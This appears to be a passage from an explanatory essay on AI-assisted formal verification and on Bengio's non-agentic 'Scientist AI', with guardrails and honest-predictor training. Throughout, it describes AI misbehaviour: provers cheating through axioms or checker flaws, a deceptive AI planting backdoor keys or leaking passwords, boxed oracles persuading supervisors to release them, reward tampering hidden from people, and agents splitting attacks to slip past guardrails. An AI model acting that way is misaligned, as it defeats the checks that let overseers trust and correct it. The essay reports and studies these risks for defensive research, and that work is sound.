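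The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), or some 600,000 for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory reserved for them. In one case, Claude went beyond ruling out crashes and proved that the decompression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its data format.

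Other teams soon reported proofs about more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Zellic and V12 believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program for the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. Experts guided the AI models that helped build the proof.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft. Earlier proofs about widely used protocols covered the design or parts of the code, whereas these connect the design's guarantees to the unmodified program as it runs on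 the processor. AI can now prove properties of software that users care about, as well as the absence of crashes.

### Why an untrusted AI can write a trustworthy proof

An unreliable language model can safely write proofs because a checker accepts each step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules.

Suppose that the claim is that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n. It holds for n = 0, because 0 × 1 = 0. Moving from n to n + 1 gives

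(n + 1)(n + 2) = n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1)

If the first term on the right is even, the sum is even too, because the second term is a multiple of 2. The claim therefore holds for every n. The checker confirms the algebra and the use of each rule. If a model instead wrote that n² is always even, the checker would reject the proof because no rule permits that step. The model could then try again, and failed attempts would use only computing time.

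This is why people can rely on proofs that nobody has read. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a system similar to Rocq. According to the article, six checkers accept the proof, although nobody can explain why it works.

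A prover can cheat without taking an invalid step, either by adding an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof, or by proving a slightly different theorem from the one requested. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes checks against both for a Lean proof of the theorem that a team of Claude agents produced in just under two weeks. Lean confirmed that the proof used only its three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

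The checker might also contain a bug. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one, because checkers are small and people can verify them. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* is more sceptical that checkers would stop a prover that tries to deceive. A mathematician is unlikely to find an obscure flaw in Lean by accident, but a capable AI could search for one. Running several separately written checkers is an easy precaution, since an attacker would have to find a flaw in each of them.

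The following table shows what happens when one part of such a project is wrong and the others are right.

| Part | Result of an error |
|---|---|
| Proof | The checker rejects it |
| Code that breaks the specification | No valid proof exists |
| Specification | A valid proof may establish the wrong property |
| Model of the processor or operating system | A valid proof may not apply to the real machine |
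| Checker | It may accept an invalid proof |

An AI can therefore write the proof and the code without anyone having to trust it. Letting the AI write the specification or the model of the machine without review is much riskier, because no checker can verify that they describe what people want.

### Errors in specifications

Such errors are common. In October 2026, according to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that accompanied OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem their paper claimed. The checker could not detect these mismatches because its input did not include the papers' prose.

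Program specifications are also hard to get right. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which AI systems write short programs and prove them correct. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 tasks. If half the specifications for short exercises are questionable, those for large systems need very careful review.

Some things have no precise specification. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a mathematical description of the language. But most people understand "Python" to mean whatever the standard interpreter does, so people could only test whether the description was right. OpenNET reports that the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

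In a good project, the part that people must trust is small. Chaudhuri and colleagues' agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal, but the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. A team of experts can read that much, though it is about as long as a 500-page book. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that searched for proofs worked on their own.

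Reviewers still have to catch specification errors that look harmless. Suppose a firewall should accept only messages with a valid signature. If the definition of "valid" includes an extra key for testing, the firewall can meet its specification and still accept messages from anyone who has that key. An engineer might leave such a key in by accident, or a deceptive AI could add one on purpose. Reviewers can look for such errors by putting an old bug back into the code. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not rule out that bug.

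Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that writing specifications and models is now the bottleneck. They discuss Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, who used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalise one of the company's programs and received 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run does not show that the program is correct, because someone still has to confirm that the model matches the program and that the properties are the right ones. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but has a similar worry. People mean very different things by "formally verified", and the label alone does not give Keles confidence in a system.

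### The network that writes the code

None of this work proves anything about Claude or the other networks that write the proofs. The library proofs would remain valid even if Claude turned out to be deceptive, because its work is checked. For the same reason, their success is no evidence that Claude is trustworthy. Each proof covers one finished program, and the next program needs a new proof. Agents also do many things besides writing code, such as sending messages and giving advice, and nobody has a specification for these.

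Even for code, a proof guarantees only the property it states. Suppose an untrusted model repairs a library and also makes it copy passwords into an output file. The new version never crashes, so it passes a proof of the kind that Anthropic published. Reviewers would need another specification that limits where the library may send information.

AI has become very good at proofs, and better provers will help with networks that are small or have simple specifications. This does not mean AI will soon prove its own safety, because a better prover cannot supply a missing definition of honesty or find a short proof where none exists.

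Easily produced proofs about code can still reduce the danger from neural networks that haven't been proved safe. A correct firewall blocks attacks on its verified functions whether the attacker is a person or an AI, and a proof that a sandbox has no exit would hold for any program inside it. But engineers would have to leave some channel open for the AI to be useful, and the proof would not cover what people do with the AI's answers.

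The ARIA programme assumes that AI can speed up verification without anyone having to trust it blindly, but Ammann also acknowledges that how much it helps depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are. An AI that drafts specifications and points out their weaknesses could save reviewers a great deal of work, but if it deliberately left out a weakness, the proof checker would not detect the omission.

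## The design of a non-agentic AI

Nobody has a specification that a proof checker could use to test advice, explanations or forecasts. Advocates of non-agentic AI instead want to make such answers trustworthy by building a system with no goal that a misleading answer could serve.

### Oracles, tools and services

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Restricting an AI to answering questions removes nearly all of its means of acting but may leave its goals in place.

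Oracles are dangerous partly because their answers affect the world as soon as someone reads them. In informal experiments where one person played a boxed AI and another its supervisor, the person playing the AI persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) therefore assumes the worst case, in which an oracle earns its highest reward by escaping, and looks for designs that are safe anyway. In one design, the oracle can only choose from a limited set of answers that people already believe to be safe. If the choices are "drug 1", "drug 2" and "drug 3", no answer can contain an argument for letting the oracle out.

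Karnofsky wanted to remove the AI's goal instead of locking it in. His tool, as quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, only recommends an action and leaves people to carry it out. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It might come up with two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person reading a tool's list would reject it.

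This safeguard fails if the reader can't see what is wrong with a plan. Karnofsky's argument also relies on programmers being able to separate calculating from acting, as they can in ordinary software. In a trained network, the same parameters hold its knowledge and any goals it has acquired, so nobody can simply delete the goals.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing a general agent's work among many separate services. Each would do a limited task, such as translating or designing chips, with limited time and resources. Together they could do most of what a general agent does, without any single system having broad and lasting aims.

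| Proposal | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Every means of acting except answers | Possibly the agent's goals |
| Tool | The step that carries out the chosen action | The search for the best action |
| Services | A single system with broad, lasting aims | Many narrow systems, some of them agents |
| Scientist AI | Goals, and most means of acting | Broad knowledge, including knowledge of agents |

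The Scientist AI is the most detailed of these designs. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is developing it with colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit he founded.

### Which part of an agent to leave out

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs ability, means of acting and goals to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. An AI scientist needs ability to be useful, so their design removes goals, and restricts the means of acting as a second line of defence.

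Even a small change in training can create a goal in their sense, a preference between outcomes that does not come from the evidence. Suppose that 30 per cent of the scans in a training set show a tumour. A network trained with the logarithmic penalty described earlier will report 30 per cent for a scan with no distinguishing features. If the designers count the penalty double whenever there is a tumour, the best answer becomes

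(2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 46 per cent

The designers' preference now shapes the answer, and by this definition the second network has a trace of a goal.

Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, doubt that the line between agentic and non-agentic AI is so sharp. One commenter on Bengio and colleagues' announcement of their paper pointed out that a developer could train an AI only to classify chess moves by quality, and it would play chess as soon as someone used its classifications to choose moves.

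Another commenter defended the proposal by treating agency as a matter of degree. Training a system on a company's share price, with many actions per second over several years, is almost certain to produce a powerful agent. Current language models, which are rewarded for completing shorter tasks, are considerably less agentic. The least agentic systems are those whose training score depends directly on their answers and not on what the answers cause. Such a system might still acquire goals by accident, but its training has not selected answers for their effects. The critic agreed that the proposed measures push away from agency but expected them to fail at superhuman levels of ability. The case for the Scientist AI is stronger in this form because it does not depend on a perfect definition of an agent.

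### How training could produce hidden goals

Bengio and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning and imitation, the two main ways of training today's models, tend to produce goals that nobody chose.

Reinforcement learning can give an agent an unintended goal even if the reward is exactly right. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

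The reward is also often wrong. An AI rewarded for reducing the number of people with deadly diseases would get a perfect score if nobody were left alive. A weak system is unlikely to find such a solution, so the danger grows as systems become more capable.

The worst case is reward tampering. Bengio and colleagues compare it to training a bear cub to do tricks for fish, when the grown bear can just take the fish. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and an AI that understood this could get the highest possible reward at every step by overwriting the number. People would stop the AI if they noticed, so it would have reason to hide its plan until they could no longer interfere. Bengio and colleagues cite a proof by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that, under fairly mild assumptions, tampering is the best policy for maximising long-term reward.

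However, training may never find the best policy. After the coin moved, the agent in the video game went to the end of the level instead of pursuing its reward. An agent with a goal like that has no particular reason to overwrite its reward. This weakens the argument about tampering but not the broader worry, because the developers didn't choose that goal either.

A model that imitates text learns from people, who have goals and sometimes lie to achieve them. It can imitate many kinds of people, depending on the prompt. Developers can't anticipate every prompt, so they can't rule out that one will make the model behave like someone who would deceive others to avoid being stopped. A model that imitates people can also exceed human ability, because it learns from far more writing than anyone could read, and many copies can work together and exchange information much faster than people can.

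A model trained to imitate text also learns to predict what people write rather than what is true. If most texts on a subject repeat a mistake, the best prediction of the next word repeats it too. Asking the model to make only true statements does not reliably fix this, because the people it imitates are sometimes mistaken or lying even when they promise to tell the truth.

### A world model that generates theories

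The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

A theory is a set of statements linked by cause and effect, such as "the pump failed" and "the cellar flooded". The world model considers many theories and gives each a weight proportional to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

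The first factor favours simple theories, and the second favours theories that fit the data. Suppose theory B takes five more bits to state than theory A. Its first factor is then 2^5 = 32 times smaller. If the data are 3.6 times as probable under B, A's weight is 32/3.6, or about nine times B's. If there are no other theories, A has about 90 per cent of the weight and B has about 10 per cent. These weights are the posterior, the probabilities that result from updating prior beliefs on data.

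The world model treats a text as evidence that someone wrote it, not as a fact about its subject. Suppose that a manufacturer's website calls its heater the safest on the market, and that the world model initially gives this a probability of 20 per cent. If manufacturers write such things 90 per cent of the time when they are true and 80 per cent of the time when they are false, the new probability is

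(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22 per cent

The claim hardly counts as evidence, because the manufacturer would probably have made it even if it were false. A model trained to imitate websites might repeat it.

This method needs a variable that stands for whether the heater really is the safest, but the data do not label one. A variable meaning "experts believe this" could explain the texts almost as well, but would give the wrong answer whenever the experts are wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to separate truth from what people say, but they have not proved that it will. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also doubts that anyone can build a formal language that maps onto reality, which researchers have attempted for decades. The design also allows statements in ordinary language, which avoids the need for a complete formal language. However,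 ordinary sentences are ambiguous, so it may be unclear what a probability refers to.

### An inference machine that answers questions

Even with a good set of theories, calculating an exact answer usually takes far too long. Estimating how likely rain is to make the grass wet is easy, but working backwards from wet grass to the probability of rain means considering snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause, in every combination. An exact answer would also require averaging over all the theories.

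The inference machine is a neural network that approximates this calculation. It receives a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. LawZero's later work calls this part the Predictor.

The world model can generate training examples for the inference machine. Go illustrates why this might work. Its rules fit on one page, but playing well requires a large network, and DeepMind's Go program surpassed human players by training on games it generated from the rules. A few good theories could similarly supply unlimited practice questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would therefore bring the answers closer to a single correct set of probabilities, whereas it makes an ordinary agent better at exploiting flaws in its reward.

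However, these probabilities are correct only relative to the theories, and a learned world model will not be exactly right, as the rules of Go were. If all its theories share a mistake, training the network on more examples from them will only teach it to reproduce the mistake more faithfully.

The world model may also miss a good theory altogether. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would start from all existing scientific theories, so that the search at least includes them. When they published the design, researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular domains.

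Several features of the design are meant to keep goals from emerging. Training uses a fixed set of data and never depends on what an answer causes in the world. The system has no memory of earlier questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next. It also refuses questions that assume something impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, so it is 0/0 when X is impossible. In that case training favours no answer over any other, so a hidden goal could determine which one the system gives.

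All of this is a long-term plan. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose fine-tuning an existing language model to suggest what might go wrong with a request. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* welcomes this step, though it argues that the full plan cannot work.

### Doing research without an agent

Bengio and colleagues first propose using the system in science, where it would suggest informative experiments for people to carry out. Suppose that two theories of a disease are equally likely. If both predict a 50 per cent chance that a blood test will be positive, the test can't distinguish them. If one theory predicts a 90 per cent chance that a second test will be positive and the other predicts 10 per cent, the result removes, on average, 0.53 of the one bit of uncertainty about which theory is right. The system would suggest the second test, and the result would be added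 to its data.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system can't learn what causes what just by observing. If people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may be good for them, or healthy people may be more likely to take it. Giving the vitamin to randomly chosen people would settle the question, but it requires action. A commenter replied that a system can partly work out causes from observation by using basic assumptions, such as that causes come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes.

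The objection is correct about passive data, but the Scientist AI could also learn from experiments. Scientists have published the results of many, and people would carry out the new ones it suggests. This may well be slower than letting an AI experiment freely, which could make it harder for the Scientist AI to compete.

The part of the design that suggests experiments is the most like an agent, because it ranks its outputs by an effect they will have, which is how much information they yield. Bengio and colleagues recognise that this part might favour experiments that tamper with the source of the information. They would exclude such experiments and screen the rest for danger.

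### Blocking an action under uncertainty

A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail against harmful actions by an agent. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Unlike the gatekeepers in Guaranteed Safe AI, it would not require a proof.

Suppose that an agent wants to change a setting in a chemical plant. Theory A has a weight of 90 per cent and gives the change a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm. Theory B has a weight of 10 per cent and gives it a 30 per cent chance. The average is

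0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.1%

A guardrail with a threshold of 1 per cent therefore blocks the change, although a system that used only its best theory would have allowed it.

If the threshold were 5 per cent, averaging would also allow the change, even though the change is very dangerous if theory B is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the plausible theory that predicts the most harm instead. They imagine a committee in which each member has a different theory and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee always acts on its members' highest estimate of harm, it will never underestimate the true risk.

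Some theories are too implausible to consider, and the paper gives two rules for dealing with them. The first multiplies each theory's weight by its estimate of harm, then relies on the theory with the largest product. The product is 0.09 per cent for A and 3 per cent for B, so the guardrail uses B's estimate of 30 per cent. The second rule ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It keeps B if the cut-off, α, is at most 0.1. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories kept.

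| Rule | Estimated risk | Threshold 1% | Threshold 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all theories | 3.1% | Block | Allow |
| Theory with the largest weight × harm | 30% | Block | Block |
| Worst theory, α = 0.05 | 30% | Block | Block |
| Worst theory, α = 0.2 | 0.1% | Allow | Allow |

With a high cut-off, the last rule is less cautious than averaging because it ignores theory B completely.

The rule has a guarantee if the cut-off is low enough. Unlucky data may make the true theory look wrong, but its weight is unlikely ever to fall very far. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of its ever dropping below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 10 per cent and δ is 5 per cent. Then there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its weight will never drop below 0.5 per cent. In that case, if α is less than 0.005, the guardrail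 will keep the true theory throughout and never underestimate the risk. The guarantee holds even if the kind of data changes over time. The rule based on products has a guarantee only for independent data from an unchanging source, and only after enough data, and there is no general figure for how much is enough.

A low cut-off makes the guardrail too cautious. If a theory with a weight of 1 per cent predicts that every action is certain to cause harm, the guardrail blocks every action, whereas averaging across theories would add only about one percentage point to each estimate of harm.

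The same trade-off appeared in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown payoffs. The game exploded if a payoff was too high, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 choices, a low cut-off led to few explosions, but the guardrail rejected almost every choice, so the agent earned little. A medium cut-off performed about as well as averaging. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed when its cut-off was 10 per cent, because taking a 10 per cent risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

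The worst-theory rule has not yet shown a clear advantage over averaging in practice. Its guarantee also requires the true theory to be among those considered. This was easy to arrange in the game, but nobody can write down a complete and exactly true theory of the world. Bengio and colleagues list how to use partial theories as an open problem.

The guardrail also needs data about harm, and someone might tamper with that data. The theories "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the sensors work. If the cut-off for discarding theories is low enough, the guardrail is likely to keep both until the sensors fail. If the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block tampering before it happens.

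### Help with building safer agents

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how. If people asked an untrusted agent for help, it could give them code with a hidden flaw that served its own goals. A system without goals would have no reason to do so.

They think people might need a safe agent to defend themselves against a dangerous one, since treaties may not stop everyone from building dangerous agents. They suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with guardrails around it, would be a good starting point. Their plan therefore postpones powerful agents until people have an adviser they can trust.

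### Predicting agents without becoming one

A system that explains the world has to explain people, companies and other AIs, all of which pursue goals. A commenter on Bengio and colleagues' announcement worried that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might draw an analogy between those agents and itself, and start to deceive.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can model agents without being one. They add that hidden goals would make a theory longer, and even ten extra bits would reduce its weight by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. Pursuing a hidden plan would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions.

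These arguments make hidden goals less likely but do not rule them out. The world model's theories already describe agents in detail, so using such a description for another purpose might take only a few more bits. The length penalty also applies to the theories, not directly to the inference machine, which is a neural network whose parameters nobody can read. Bengio and colleagues agree that this threat needs more research.

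They also claim that the system would have no situational awareness, or knowledge of its own place in the world. The critic with the chess example found this implausible, because a powerful system that forms hypotheses about the world will probably form some about itself. Its training data might include papers about its design. The lack of memory makes such knowledge harder to use, and users can avoid asking about the system.

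Self-knowledge is dangerous mainly when combined with a goal, and the critic suspected that even an accurate predictor could be able to pursue one. Several models of the world may fit the data yet yield different answers to some questions, and a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. An exact average over all theories would remove that choice, but the inference machine only approximates the average, and nobody knows how much choice remains.

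Another commenter pointed out that a less agentic system may need more computing power to reach a given level of ability. If more computing power makes agency more likely, some or all of the benefit could disappear. Measuring this effect may take experiments.

### Plans that people carry out

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* gives the example of someone asking the system how to cure cancer. The system might answer with a series of steps, one of which is to build an agent that cures cancer. Anyone who followed the advice would create the kind of system the design is supposed to avoid. One commenter on the announcement went further and argued that any system whose advice people follow is an agent.

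The reply to that comment suggests a useful test, which is whether the system would change its recommendation if people intended to do the opposite of whatever it recommends. An agent that wants a certain outcome would change its recommendation to get it, while a truthful predictor would give the same answer, leaving aside predictions that influence their own truth. By this test, a system doesn't become an agent just because people follow its advice.

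However, the safety of such a system depends heavily on what people ask it. "What is the probability that this drug will shrink this tumour?" is a question about a fact, but answering "Which plan is most likely to eliminate cancer?" requires a search through possible plans. The chosen plan may have terrible side effects that the question did not rule out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals. A scaffold could then turn the system into an agent by carrying out its plans. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the Scientist AI to screen questions and answers, but they rely on security measures and the law to deal with people who remove the screen.

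Short answers, like those of Armstrong and O'Rorke's restricted oracle, would reduce the danger. A whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, far too little to contain a harmful program. But people could still put together a long plan from many short answers, and the Scientist AI is also supposed to explain its reasoning in as much depth as users want.

### Forecasts that leave out the forecaster

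A forecast can change what it predicts. To keep the system from influencing events in this way, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

Such a forecast may be inaccurate once people see it. Suppose the system correctly predicts that there will be 10,000 cases of flu if its forecast remains secret. A health agency then publishes the forecast, people stay at home, and only 6,000 fall ill. The system answered the question correctly, but a hospital that relied on the answer would have prepared for too many patients.

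This matters most for elections, markets and epidemics, where people react to forecasts. It matters little for a prediction about a molecule, because the prediction does not change the molecule. It also matters little for a guardrail, because its task is to predict what would happen if an agent's action went ahead.

The assumption also has to be plausible. If the data make it obvious that the system exists, a question about a world without it assumes something nearly impossible, and the answer may be meaningless. It is safer to assume only that someone deletes this particular answer. A second copy of the system can then assess whether publishing the answer would do harm, without changing the answer.

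### A guard as capable as the agent

A guardrail may fail to recognise a dangerous action if the agent understands more than the guardrail does. For example, the agent could divide an attack into many steps that each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

This condition is hard for a new design to meet. The strongest agents come from methods that companies have scaled up for years, while Bengio and colleagues knew of no attempt to use their preferred methods on that scale. A guardrail for a narrow system is more realistic, because a Scientist AI could model much more of the world than a program that only drives a car.

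A guardrail can partly make up for a lack of ability by being cautious. It can block actions that it recognises it doesn't understand, and spend more computing time on difficult cases, looking for explanations that expose a loophole. Caution works better against actions that look strange than against those that look ordinary. A guardrail that blocks everything it can't understand will also block much of what makes a more capable agent useful. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper leaves open how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates.

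However capable it is, a guardrail cannot protect anyone from a developer who runs an agent without one.

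## A mathematical safety argument for an honest predictor

The Scientist AI of 2025 left open the risk that its Predictor, a neural network whose parameters nobody can read, might acquire a hidden goal while learning to predict. In July 2026 LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in which a team under Bengio tries to prove that this is very unlikely. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

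The team first argues that training moves the Predictor towards honest probabilities. It then argues that, on the way there, training is unlikely to produce a network whose errors add up to serious harm.

### Two kinds of record

Every record in the training data has one of two forms. A factual record is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven theorem. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, a statement that a particular source wrote something at a particular time. For example, "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards" is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating upwards. "Hello!" and "Red is the best colour" make no claim about the world, so they appear in the data only as communication acts.

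After training, people can use the factual form to ask how likely a statement is to be true. But very few records outside science and mathematics have this form, so the Predictor might never learn what it means in history or politics. Therefore, whenever the system explains why someone wrote X, one of the candidate explanations must be "X is true", and the Predictor must give it a probability. This gives the Predictor practice with the factual form on every subject in the data, although nobody supplies the correct answers.

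The argument assumes that "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning under this training. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) named this assumption when a listener asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He has arguments that the meaning should not drift, but he can't completely rule out drift, and he proposes tests that compare the meaning with an ordinary language model's understanding.

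The safety argument also applies only to a Predictor trained from scratch on such records. A network that has already learned to imitate people may have picked up their goals, so the guarantee would not cover a fine-tuned language model, though fine-tuning one would still yield useful evidence.

### The probabilities that training aims for

As in the 2025 design, the training target is the posterior. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is zero only if every answer equals the posterior. If the posterior probability of rain is 30 per cent, an answer of 30 per cent adds nothing to the loss, while an answer of 10 or 50 per cent increases it.

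Bengio's team calls the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior beliefs and the data, with no separate step that decides what to report. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor. The team also assumes that at least one of the causal models under consideration is correct, and that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect.

Since nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, the design includes an Explainer, a second model that proposes statements relevant to a question. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes "there will be a storm". If the Predictor gives a storm a probability of 30 per cent, and closure 80 per cent with a storm and 5 per cent without one, the combined answer is

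0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5%

If the Predictor's direct answer were 5 per cent, the loss would penalise the inconsistency. The system can average over several sets of proposed statements, and people can read the steps.

The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor evaluates its proposals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the pair to an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier. But a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code that people have read, which makes it easier to trust than the Predictor, a large network whose honesty is itself in question.

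### Knowledge that the Predictor does not state

A network may represent a fact internally without its answers reflecting it. Researchers call the problem of getting such facts out "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio concedes that the Scientist AI does not solve it, but argues that the remaining failures are tolerable. Suppose people read an answer close to 100 per cent as "true", one close to 0 as "false" and anything else as "unknown". With enough data and computing power, he argues, people can trust the Predictor when it is confident, although it may still answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. A guardrail can handle those cases by blocking any action whose safety is unknown.

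The 2026 paper makes the claim precise. With a margin of 10 per cent, for example, a confident error is an answer above 95 per cent when the posterior is below 90, or an answer below 5 when the posterior is above 10. The paper proves that the share of such errors among the questions people ask falls towards zero as training continues. However, the proof assumes that the answers converge to the posterior on nearly all of those questions. The result follows almost directly from that assumption, because an answer within five points of the posterior can't be a confident error by this definition.

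Most questions about harm can't be answered with certainty in advance. The paper therefore uses statements about the probability of harm, such as "the posterior probability of harm is between 1 and 2 per cent", which are already true or false given the data and the prior beliefs. The Predictor can learn to judge such statements, and a guardrail can add a margin for the remaining error.

Even rare errors add up when people ask enough questions. Random errors would seldom combine into a disaster, but they would be much more dangerous if some process inside the network produced them exactly where a harmful plan needed them. The paper acknowledges that such a process could use representations that the Explainer never puts into words, and relies on its safety theorem to show that this is improbable.

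### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. The player could be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A Predictor could learn a similar trick if its training rewarded forecasts that came true after publication.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. No part of the training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects them to cause. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as less obvious kinds of selection. For example, a company that trained ten Predictors and kept the one that made the smallest errors in use would be selecting partly for any ability to make the world more predictable.

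The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of its own answers, because training only compares those forecasts with the posterior. If people later observe what an answer caused, they may add the observation to the data for a future Predictor, but not to the current training run.

The paper also states the requirement formally. If the prior beliefs treat two futures as equivalent, such as heads and tails in tomorrow's toss of a fair coin, swapping them must not change the training.

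One of the paper's examples shows what this kind of symmetry can exclude. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. The probability that it moves right equals whatever the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25 and 75 per cent. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate, and the Predictor could steer the marker to +10 by announcing 75 per cent whenever it was to the left of +10 and 25 per cent whenever it was to the right. But a Predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't do this. If it announces 75 per cent at −5, it must announce 25 per cent at +5, which makes the marker more likely to move away from +10.

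Steering towards 0 passes the test because 0 is its own mirror image, so the symmetry excludes only some hidden aims. The paper notes that the protection depends on how many equivalent alternatives to an outcome the query language can express, but it does not analyse this. That is a large gap, because naming a mirror image for a power cut or a coup is much harder than naming one for +10.

### Releasing or withholding an answer

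The Predictor's answers go to a scaffold, which decides whether to release them. For each answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if people see the answer and how likely it is if they don't. It then compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the probability of harm is 0.2 per cent if the scaffold releases the answer and 0.1 per cent if it withholds it. The increase is

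ln(0.002/0.998) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 0.69

With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold withholds the answer and returns a marker that means "no prediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates that the steps have a 55 per cent chance of working. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing the 55 per cent figure would cause harm, so the user doesn't see it.

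Log-odds are sensitive to changes in small risks, which is useful when the harm is a catastrophe, but much less sensitive when the risk is already high. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 20 to 25 per cent increases the log-odds by only 0.29, so the scaffold would allow it under the same threshold. Yet it adds five percentage points of risk, 50 times as much as the answer the scaffold blocked. A designer who cared about total harm would need a second limit, in percentage points.

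Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose ten answers each add 0.4 to the log-odds, and the scaffold compares each with a baseline that already includes the earlier ones. If it releases all ten, a risk of 0.1 per cent grows to about 5 per cent. Bengio's team recognises this problem. The safety argument needs a separate assumption that even a perfect Predictor's answers, filtered by this rule, would keep the total increase within an acceptable limit. Engineers would have to show that this assumption holds for each use, for instance by giving the system a fixed risk budget.

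The rule also treats not answering as the safe choice. This is reasonable for a question about toxins, but not when a doctor needs to know the antidote. The paper leaves such cases to further analysis.

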